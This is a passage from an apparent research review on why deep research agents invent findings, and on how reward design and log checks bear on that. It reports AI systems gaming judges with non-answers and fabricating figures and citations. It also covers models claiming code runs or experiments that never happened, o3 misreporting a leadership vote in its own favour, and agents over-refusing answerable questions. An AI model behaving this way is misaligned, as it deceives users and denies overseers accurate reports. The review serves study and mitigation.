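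An invented figure in an otherwise thorough report would also appear alongside good work, so a policy might learn to invent figures relatively early in training. This is only a guess, because CHERRL didn't test invented content.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often the policy produces each exploit. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates its exposure:

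exposure = (share of responses that contain the exploit) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Multiplied by the 256 responses in each training step, this gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on math problems with whole-number answers, and a judge compared each response with the correct answer. The exploits were 14 kinds of non-answer. Some were nearly empty, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Others were unsupported assertions, such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

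The original model produced these exploits only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the model on examples before reinforcement learning. In three runs without planted exploits, the policy did not exploit its judge in 300 steps, even though that judge was the most easily fooled of those in the main tests.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure, which combines how often the policy produced an exploit with how often the judge accepted it. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest production rate in only two. In a follow-up run, the assertion about advanced algorithms appeared in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gives about 3.3 rewarded cases per step. The judge accepted another assertion, that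 unspecified theorems proved the answer, 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.6% of responses, which gives about 1.4 rewarded cases per step. As predicted, the policy exploited the assertion about algorithms, starting at step 60.

Fixing one error at a time helped little. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the exploit that had dominated the original run, but the policy switched to another exploit with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

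Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's comparison within a group explains why. With eight responses per group, if the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

That is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the responses and 0.7 when it accepts 65%. A fake that the judge accepts therefore has much more influence on a problem where honest attempts usually fail.

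Applying this to research agents is an inference. Lyu and colleagues studied one small model using planted non-answers and mathematics problems, whereas an agent that fills a gap writes a plausible sentence in a long report. If the rule carries over, gap-filling probably has a high exposure. Policies may fill gaps without being taught to, since a model's ordinary answers to ImpossibleRubrics tasks often fell short of the benchmark's standard for honesty. Judges may also accept gap-filling more readily, because Lyu's judges had the correct answer and a judge of an open research question doesn't. Questions with missing evidence also resemble the hard problems, since an honest report can't meet a criterion that demands the missing figure.

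However, an invented figure usually affects one criterion among many, while each of Lyu's non-answers determined the whole reward. Everything else in the report could easily have more influence on whether it scores above its group's average, which would slow the learning or hide the effect.

Before training, a developer could estimate how often training would reward invented findings. The developer would have the starting policy write reports on questions known to have no answer, count the invented findings, and check how many the training judge credits.

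## Invented content in the reports of deep research systems

Several groups have audited reports written by finished research agents, many of them commercial, and found a lot of invented content. But the companies have published very little about their training rewards, so the audits don't show why the agents invent content.

### A benchmark of demanding requests

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the phone maker OPPO sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports. They first built a benchmark called FINDER by having seven experts expand the 100 short requests in an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, into detailed ones. One original request asked only how "need for closure", a dislike of ambiguity, affects people's acceptance of misinformation. The new version asks for a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology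 and results sections and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals.

Some requests require work that an agent can't do by searching and reading. For example, one calls for interviews with five to eight industry experts. An honest report would leave out the interviews and explain why.

Experts also wrote three to five checklist items for each task, 419 in total, which work like rubric criteria. One item for the misinformation task requires the report to assess the validity of the studies it cites.

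The list of failure types, called DEFT, came out of the reports themselves in three stages:

1. Five language models labeled the failures in each research run, starting from a few labels taken from earlier studies and adding new ones as needed. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rare labels left 51.
2. The researchers grouped these labels into 14 types over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently annotated a sample of runs, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions.
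3. The researchers sorted the 14 types into three groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

They then coded 36 runs by two agents that they had left out until then, and needed no new types.

The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", at 18.95% of the total. It covers plausible but unfounded methods, data or case histories that imitate scholarly work. Another 4.31% of failures were "deficient analytical rigor", which includes not mentioning uncertainty, ignoring whether a task is feasible, and stating unverified conclusions too confidently.

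These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how many reports contain invented content. The total number of failures in the generation group can be calculated from the published scores, because each score equals 100 × cos(failures/100 × π/2). OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 43.99, which corresponds to 71 generation failures in 100 tasks. Kimi K2 had 87 and the open agent MiroFlow had 90. These counts also include formatting and structural faults.

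Systems could evidently do well on the checklist despite such failures. MiroFlow's English version passed 72% of its checklist items, more than any other system, and Kimi K2 passed 67%. The o3 agent had fewer generation failures than either but passed only 58%.

### What the fabrication label covers

The published example of fabrication is an essay on three investors that Kimi K2 wrote for a user who had asked for authoritative data. According to the essay, the family fund of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Private investors rarely publish such figures, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably made this one up. Their inference is reasonable, but they didn't show that the figure was false.

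Other invented content appears under different labels. One user wanted a report on AI-assisted psychotherapy based only on original, peer-reviewed papers. The agent listed 24 references and wrote that "all references have been cross-verified", but some of the links were dead and at least one reference was to a review or commentary. The researchers coded this as a verification failure, a type that makes up 8.72% of the total, although the agent had also claimed a check it evidently hadn't carried out.

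A report by Perplexity's agent is the closest match to the blood-pressure example. The user wanted a review of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors, using data from bibliographic databases. The agent couldn't access the databases, but it kept to its 11-chapter plan and filled the chapters with content it generated itself. The researchers coded this as rigid planning, which accounts for 5.60% of failures. All invented content would therefore probably make up more than 19%.

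Some fabrication labels may also be wrong. In a sample analysis of a report on plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking program, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed two dates in July 2025 as "entirely false future events" and treated a plugin called Bases as invented. But July 2025 had passed by the time the paper appeared in December, and Obsidian released an official Bases plugin that year. A model with outdated knowledge can mistake fresh search results for fabrication. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the later coding, agreed well with human experts (0.82 and 0.85 for two agents, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those figures measure agreement on the three broad groups, not on the 14 types.

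This method cannot establish that the invented content is "strategic". The definition includes the purpose of creating "a false impression of credibility", but the coders had only the reports and the run records. From these they could tell that a figure looked authoritative and lacked a source, but not whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. Better evidence of a strategy would be a reasoning record in which the model notes that it has no source for a figure and decides to include it anyway. For the Perplexity report, Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest the simpler explanation that language models match patterns and fill in templates.

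### How common invented content is

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, counted affected reports instead of failures. They ran two open agent frameworks on DeepResearch Bench, the source of FINDER's tasks, and used GPT-5 to look for passages that the retrieved sources barely supported. The agents tended to write such passages when evidence was incomplete. GPT-5 found them in 80 of 100 reports by Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, and in 25 of 100 by Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5.

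The gap can't be credited to either the framework or the model, because both differed. GPT-5 was also judging its own reports and may have been lenient with them. Even without such a bias, judges miss many faults of this kind, as the tests with planted faults showed.

The two agents were much closer on overall report quality, at 0.48 and 0.54. A judge sets this score by comparing each report with a reference report on coverage, depth, readability and how well it follows instructions, and 0.5 means the report is as good as the reference. Factual accuracy isn't one of the four qualities, which may be why the large difference in unsupported content had so little effect on the score.

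In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (first published in January 2026 and since revised), Zhan, Fan and colleagues studied five commercial systems, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open one from Salesforce. They reconstructed each search from what the system displayed, split the text into single claims, and compared each claim with the documents it cited. If those didn't support it, they checked everything else the system had retrieved. They counted a claim as misattributed if another retrieved document supported it, and usually as fabricated if none did.

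The systems fabricated between 9.8% (Perplexity) and 15.1% (Grok) of their claims in this sense. The Salesforce agent fabricated relatively little, at 10.6%, but misattributed 21.4% of its claims. A true statement from the model's memory can count as fabricated here, as can a claim from a document that the system read but didn't display. The rates also don't describe everyday use. Zhan and colleagues tested a larger pool of questions on two other agents, kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination, and added 25 unanswerable ones.

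Two people checked the automatic evaluation on 20 research runs, covering about 8,800 claims, actions and other units. They found problems with 71% of the units in the first round and about 4% in the third. The researchers refined the evaluator using the same runs, so its error rate on new runs is probably higher than 4%. The evaluator was 95.2% accurate on an established fact-checking dataset.

### Systems that answer too often or too rarely

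The unanswerable questions directly test whether a system admits it has found nothing. To write them, Zhan and colleagues took hard questions that had answers and changed one detail in each. One question asks for the first footballer from his country of birth to play in the English Premier League, and gives several clues about him. Changing his star sign from Taurus to Scorpio leaves no player who fits. The researchers spent about 30 minutes per question making sure it had no answer.

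Each system also got 25 answerable questions. It attempted every question twice, and the researchers counted a question as correct if either attempt was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from their overall rejection rates and could be off by up to three questions.

| System | Answerable: right answer | Unanswerable: reported no answer | Answerable: reported no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
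| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Zhan and colleagues describe Gemini and Grok as overconfident and Qwen and Salesforce as overconservative. They place OpenAI and Perplexity in between and say only these two could distinguish the two kinds of question.

The last column suggests a different reading, because the Salesforce agent reported no answer equally often for both kinds of question. A user could not tell from its refusals whether an answer existed. Perplexity's agent refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI's and Qwen's agents refused unanswerable questions more often, and Qwen's got none of the answerable questions right.

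A developer who looked only at the unanswerable questions would rank the Salesforce agent first, although it answered none of the answerable ones correctly. A generous reward for "not found" could train agents to over-refuse in this way.

Some of these refusals were honest and reasonable. The answerable questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark designed to be hard, and an agent that found nothing is right to report that. An agent can also answer an unanswerable question without inventing anything. It might name the footballer who fits every clue except the star sign, which would help a user who had misremembered the sign, especially if the agent mentioned the mismatch. That response counts as an error under the scoring.

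A newer benchmark, *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), handles this better by giving partial credit. It tested nine models on 100 tasks, each a table of 64 figures to fill in, such as a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle. Some figures are not public. For those, "not available" with a justification earns 1 point, a wide range with an estimation method earns 0.5, and a precise number earns 0.

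Two people then classified 500 failed entries. For the four best models, 22% of failures were precise numbers where the right response was a range or "not available", compared with 38% for the other five. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, so inventing precise numbers was still a common failure in models much newer than those in FINDER. As with FINDER, these are shares of failures, so the best models' lower share doesn't by itself prove that they invented fewer numbers.

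### Questions with missing details

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested whether agents point out when a question is missing information. They removed details from existing research questions, choosing the kinds of detail that three junior researchers had left out of their own questions to DR Tulu. Most of these were technical terms, limits on scope, and preferences about the answer.

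One question asked about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score on the original question's rubric fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The table shows how agents responded to questions with all of these details removed or blurred. The ranges cover three benchmarks.

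| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |
| GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |

The agents were mostly answering a different question from the one the user had in mind, without mentioning it, rather than inventing evidence. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly when details were missing, although it was only about 50% for DR Tulu and 71% for GPT-5.4 to begin with. This check didn't cover claims without citations.

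The scores gave the agents little incentive to point out problems. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more points than those that showed no sign of noticing a problem. This is probably because agents stated assumptions mainly for the vaguest questions, which were also the hardest to answer well. A judge with a rubric for the original question can't credit a sensible assumption that turns out to be wrong unless a criterion allows for it.

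### Rival explanations

Judged rewards could explain much of the invented content in these reports, but so could several other causes.

One possible cause is failed retrieval. In FINDER, fabrication tended to occur alongside failures to gather enough outside information, and the Perplexity agent started filling in chapters after it couldn't reach the databases. In *DeepWeb-Bench*, however, only 12–14% of failures came from missing a publicly available source. When three models searched comparable sources for one undisclosed figure, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog, DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated a range, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available". *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants one misleading document among accurate ones, found that agents could fail even after retrieving decisive evidence against that document. Failed retrieval explains why a report has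 a gap, but not why the agent filled it instead of mentioning it.

Habits from pretraining could explain why these systems fill gaps with invented content. A model trained on thousands of research papers has learned that a results section contains numbers and that a software review quotes users. When asked for a report with interviews, it can easily write as if someone had conducted them. This would happen without any reward for invention, though later training could strengthen or weaken the habit. Wen and colleagues found a related pattern in searches. When a question lacked details, agents used more search terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had retrieved, so these terms probably came from the models' training.

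The prompts could also lead agents to invent content. FINDER's requests require long reports with fixed sections, minimum numbers of references and sometimes research that the agent can't do. Most systems' citations were less accurate on FINDER than on the shorter original requests, and Zhang and colleagues think the stricter prompts are the likely reason. But Yu and colleagues found unsupported content in 25% and 80% of reports on tasks from the original benchmark, so FINDER's added requirements can't be the whole explanation. Developers also give commercial products instructions that users don't see, and these may push an agent toward a complete report or toward caution.

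Inferring a system's training from its behavior is risky. The Salesforce agent often refuses, for example, but it is a framework that can run on general models such as GPT-4o or GPT-5, so the refusals may come from its instructions and workflow rather than from training with a reward for research reports. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method locates errors in the research process but doesn't identify what causes them inside the model.

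The measurements are a further weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that almost all evidence of unreliable agent reports comes from expert review or a single language-model judge. A different judge might change the rates considerably, as changing the verifier did in ImpossibleRubrics.

To measure how much the reward contributes to invention, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the base model, prompts and search results the same, then count inventions on questions with known gaps. DR Tulu would be a good first test because its developers trained it to imitate GPT-5's research before they used any judged reward. Giving the same unanswerable questions to the versions from before and after the judged-reward training would show whether that training made invention more common.

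## Claims of work that was never done

One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study invented work as well as results. It wrote that it had cross-verified all its references, although some of the links were dead. Readers depend on such statements because they can't repeat every search or experiment, and neither can a judge that sees only the report. The best-documented case of invented work involves OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was tested as a plain chatbot rather than as a research agent.

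### The lost prime number

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They collected more than 1,000 conversations. People wrote the user's messages in some, and in the others a language model played the user and tried to draw out false claims. The researchers then searched the transcripts with Docent, Transluce's tool for finding unusual behavior in large collections of transcripts.

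This version of o3 had no tool for running code, so any claim that it had run code was false. Most audits of agents are harder because the auditor first has to work out what the agent did.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a large number and, when challenged, cited "overwhelming statistical evidence" that it was prime. When pressed further, the model claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and it printed the supposed output and timings. But the number was divisible by 3. The model then blamed a typing error and wrote that it had generated a real prime, which was now lost.

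Only about 0.6% of odd 150-digit numbers are prime, so a model that writes down one that looks prime will nearly always be wrong. Readers can't tell whether the number is prime by looking at it, so they rely heavily on the model's claim to have tested it.

In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. Chowdhury and colleagues also counted 352 instances in which it gave detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would have encountered the problem, because the investigator was looking for it and kept asking how the model had got its answers.

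OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the predecessors of o3, also claimed to have used code tools they didn't have. The o-series reasoning models did so more often than OpenAI's GPT models.

### What might have caused it

Chowdhury and colleagues list several causes that could affect any chatbot:

- In pretraining, a model learns from text by people who really did run code on their laptops.
- People who rate answers usually can't check whether the model ran any code, so they may reward it for claiming that it did.
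- A question such as "what did your program print?" assumes that there was a program, and a model that tends to agree with users may go along with the assumption.
- A model that had a code tool in training may write as if it still has one when it doesn't.

None of these explains why the o-series was worse, so they suggest two further causes. One is training with rewards based only on outcomes. If the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, a model that can't solve a problem loses nothing by guessing. The same reward could also teach it to imitate a code tool. If writing out a short program and its imagined output helps the model solve some problems, training reinforces the imitation, and the model might later present an imagined run as a real one.

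The other cause they suggest is missing memory. Before it answers, an o-series model writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see, and the software removes this reasoning from the model's context before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model found its answer, the model no longer has the record it would need to describe its method accurately, so it can either admit that or make up a plausible method. The conversation about the prime fits this explanation, because the model told the story about SymPy in reply to later questions.

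These causes are all conjecture. Transluce could only talk to the model, not retrain it or restore its earlier reasoning. The comparison between the o-series and the GPT models is some evidence that reasoning training matters, but the two families differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward. OpenAI could easily test the memory explanation by leaving the earlier reasoning in the context, asking the same follow-up questions and counting the false claims.

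Even if outcome-based rewards cause these false claims, the case for blaming judged rewards is weaker. If a reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a stored one, the sentence "I checked this with SymPy" has no effect on it. A judge might give points for that sentence. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models' training and tests, OpenAI states that it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on the models' reasoning. That description fits either kind of reward.

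OpenAI's system card figures, quoted by the programmer Willison, show a similar pattern for false facts, as opposed to false actions. On PersonQA, an internal test, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and o1 answered 47%, but o3 hallucinated on 33% and o1 on 16%. OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no answer to 37% of them and o3 to 8%. A reward for guessing would produce that difference, but so would many other changes between two models.

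### Agents that forget what they made up

Missing memory is a bigger problem for agents that work for days. The AI Village is a long-running project in which language models, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what these agents told outsiders and one another about their work.

Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude agents promoted it by email. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the tool down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another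 agent had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the charity had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally".

Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals. Its memory file, which the software included in every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of approval. Tekofsky found nothing in the file or the reasoning that connected the two.

The agents later promoted a puzzle game with invented player numbers and testimonials from teachers. This time, nobody had given them a misleading claim to repeat. The only reasoning behind the invented numbers was a note about "user growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like a description of a template section yet to be filled in.

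Agents also reported work they had not done. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. It also reported sending outreach emails and setting up pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. Opus 4 built web pages with no working functions, ran a perfunctory test on one, and reported success.

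o3's false claims often began as placeholder data that it made up when it couldn't find the real data. It saved the placeholders in its memory, and when the software later compressed that memory, the label marking them as fake could disappear. Tekofsky compared o3 with the other agents and found that it was unusually prone to inventing placeholders and then treating them as real. In another case, users asked o3 for the result of a vote on whether it should stay on as leader. It reported a result in its own favor without checking, when nine of the 13 votes were against it.

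The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and Tekofsky had not noticed any agent write in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. An agent can deceive without writing down a plan, so this doesn't rule out intent. Searching for stated intentions would have caught none of these falsehoods, but checking the inbox, the vote count or the files would have exposed most of them.

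Tekofsky picked striking examples and gave no rates. The agents differed a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, but it tended to get discouraged and give up on tasks, sometimes blaming its own mistakes on software faults. GPT-5 also sent seven and made up endorsements. All these models are now old. The Village didn't train its agents, so whatever pushed them toward self-serving claims came from earlier training, the goals they were given, or each other's messages.

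### Measurements on newer models

Tests in Anthropic's 2026 system cards come closer to measuring the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than the other Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty. But Anthropic's definition of honesty also includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not manipulating people, so the result covers much more than claims about work.

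A more specific test measures how often models summarize their coding work dishonestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the June system card, reports rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Few developers would have kept using a coding agent that misdescribed two thirds of its everyday work, so the test almost certainly uses situations where a false summary is especially likely. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will encounter false summaries.

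The fall from 65.2% to 4.6% shows that false summaries aren't an unavoidable result of training agents with reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the rate.

A model with a low rate on one test can still show related faults in real use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, which Anthropic (2026) describes in a single card. Anthropic's staff used the model for their own work before its release, and *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, describes the company's review of 886 of those sessions. The review identified six recurring patterns of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and it presented guesses as facts. If it writes "The bug is in the cache" without looking, it hasn't claimed to have done any work, but a colleague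 who reads the sentence will probably assume that somebody looked.

Broader tests are harder to interpret. Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioral audit, in which one model puts another through simulated situations. The April version ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card. It also gave the tested model real tools on an isolated computer, so an auditor can compare the model's account of its work with what happened on the machine. By September the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far. But an overall score combines many kinds of misbehavior, so it can improve even if the model claims work it hasn't done just as often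 as before.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for audit sessions in which the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's rates of 43% of sessions for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, and complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. A model that suspects someone will check its work has a reason to describe it accurately, so audits could understate the rate of false claims in ordinary use.

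The November card for Mythos 5.2 contains a different kind of failure. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Quitting becomes fabrication if the model then describes results it never obtained. A score based on the finished report could easily favor those invented results over an honest, if not very helpful, admission that the model stopped early.

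### What a judge of the final report can't see

Suppose two agents have to test whether a new training method improves accuracy. One trains the model five times and writes that accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average over five runs. The other trains nothing and writes the same sentence. A reward that depends only on the report must give both agents the same score, however capable the judge is. Under GRPO they then get the same advantage, so the update reinforces both running the experiment and skipping it.

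In practice, an agent that invents its results may score higher than one that runs the experiments, because real experiments can crash, run out of time or give disappointing results. A more detailed rubric would not help much. If a criterion is "reports the number of runs and their spread", the agent can invent those numbers as easily as it invented the first ones. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that a model can take a shortcut and still produce output that looks correct.

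The missing information is in the log of actions. The software that runs an agent can record every search, command and file, along with what came back, and the agent can't edit this record if the developer stores it elsewhere. A check against the log would go like this:

1. Pick out the statements in the report about what the agent did, such as "we trained the model five times".
2. Turn each one into something the log can confirm, here five completed training runs with different random seeds.
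3. Look for those entries and compare the recorded output with the figures in the report.
4. Withhold credit from claims without matching entries, and penalize those that the log contradicts.

A search agent's log would show whether it opened the pages it cites. The log for o3 would have been empty, so a reader could have seen immediately that it hadn't done the work it claimed.

| Statement in the report | What the log can settle | What it leaves open |
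|---|---|---|
| "We trained the model five times" | Whether five runs finished, and their results | Whether the comparison was fair |
| "All references have been verified" | Whether the agent opened each one | Whether they support the text |
| "A search of three registries found no trial" | Whether the agent searched all three | Whether it used sensible search terms |
| "I checked the proof step by step" | Very little | Nearly everything |

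How good the check has to be depends on when the agent is tempted. Take an illustration with made-up numbers. A report of a successful experiment earns 1 point and an honest report of a failed one earns b. The check catches a false report with probability c, in which case it earns nothing. Once an experiment has failed, claiming success earns 1 − c on average, so lying pays when

c < 1 − b

An agent that hasn't started yet also has the chance of a real success. If that chance is s, doing the work and reporting it honestly earns s + (1 − s)b on average, so skipping the experiment and inventing a result pays when

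c < (1 − s)(1 − b)

With b = 0.25 and s = 0.4, the check has to catch more than 45% of reported experiments that never took place and more than 75% of failed experiments that the agent reports as successes. Catching an experiment that never took place should be fairly easy, since the log contains no trace of it. Catching a misreported failure is harder, because the checker has to notice that the output in the log doesn't match the report. As the task gets harder (s falls), the first threshold gets closer to the second.

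Giving a judge the log may not be enough. In *Time to REFLECT*, even the best judge failed on nearly half of the tool-use records that contained a planted fault. A program that counts training runs or compares two numbers doesn't have this weakness, so it makes sense to leave as little as possible to the judge. Some judgment is still needed to decide which log entries a sentence refers to, and a vague sentence such as "extensive testing confirmed the result" refers to none in particular.

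Once the log affects the reward, the agent also has a reason to make the log look good. It can run a script that only prints "all tests passed", or open 24 references and read none of them. DR Tulu's small reward for searching could similarly have encouraged pointless searches. The checker therefore has to look at what a command did as well as whether it ran. For important results, it can rerun the code on a clean machine.

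In OpenAI's confessions method, a model gives its answer and then writes a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission in it doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Confessions could reveal shortcuts that leave no trace in a log, such as skipping the check of a proof. But a model can only confess to what it still has a record of, and the AI Village's o3 had often lost track of which of its data were fake.

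A judge needs the log to verify null results as much as to verify successes. An agent can write "I searched three trial registries and found no trial in patients over eighty" without searching at all. If a developer starts giving points for such statements and the judge sees only the report, the easiest way to earn the points is to skip the search.

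## Giving partial credit for "I don't know"

If agents invent results because honesty earns too little reward, the obvious remedy is to increase that reward. Most experiments on this use short questions with stored answers instead of reports. Their rewards are answer-matching rewards, even when a language model does the matching. Researchers can change only the reward and count how many answers become right, wrong or "I don't know", which shows cause and effect more clearly than the studies of reports do. But unlike a short answer, a report can be partly right, partly wrong and partly missing. Most of these experiments also used fairly small open models from 2024.

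### Training on right answers alone

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how abstention changes when only right answers are rewarded. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

They then tested the models on word problems that can't be solved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training. In one puzzle, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The unsolvable version omits that the run starts at 1. A model trained only on right answers made up the missing fact by assuming there were 18 numbers, then reasoned correctly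 from that to answer 37.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unsolvable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and didn't change on a harder set. The remedy barely affected the smallest model, which still refused only 4%.

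Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, although the added problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But the answerable questions in their tests were all mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

Search agents also abstain less often after training. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained from the same model with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions that require combining several facts, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 18.75% before training to 3.65% after, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%.

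In whole questions, abstentions fell from 15 to 3 after training, while right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to 36. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, the agent's score rose from 1 to 5, so the training did not make it worse overall. But when the trained agent failed to find an answer, it almost never told the user.

### A reward between right and wrong

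*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-level reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-level reward gives both −1, so each has an advantage of zero. The three-level reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

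The three-level reward can also discourage abstention. In a group that also contains right answers, an abstention scores above average only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the exam rule with a penalty of one point per error, so abstaining scores better on average when the chance of being right is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is the same for every question, and proposes rewarding abstention more on hard questions than on easy ones.

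Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average percentages when the models also received retrieved documents. The remaining answers were nearly all abstentions.

| Training reward | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.7 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
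| Two levels | 52.2 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| Three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

Moving from two reward levels to three lowered Llama's right answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 28.9 points. For Qwen, the drops were 10.3 and 35.5 points. Each model therefore gave three to four fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost, which is a good tradeoff for medical questions but perhaps a bad one for trivia.

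On CRAG itself, training raised Llama's right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%. The drawback was clearest on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where Llama abstained on about 69% of the questions and got 15.0% right, compared with 26.1% under the two-level reward. It evidently abstained on some questions that it could have learned to answer.

In principle, a developer could make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues set this reward to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports much less control with the same method. At −1, where abstaining earned no more than an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 they answered far fewer questions, but raising the reward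 further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 did not make them steadily more cautious.

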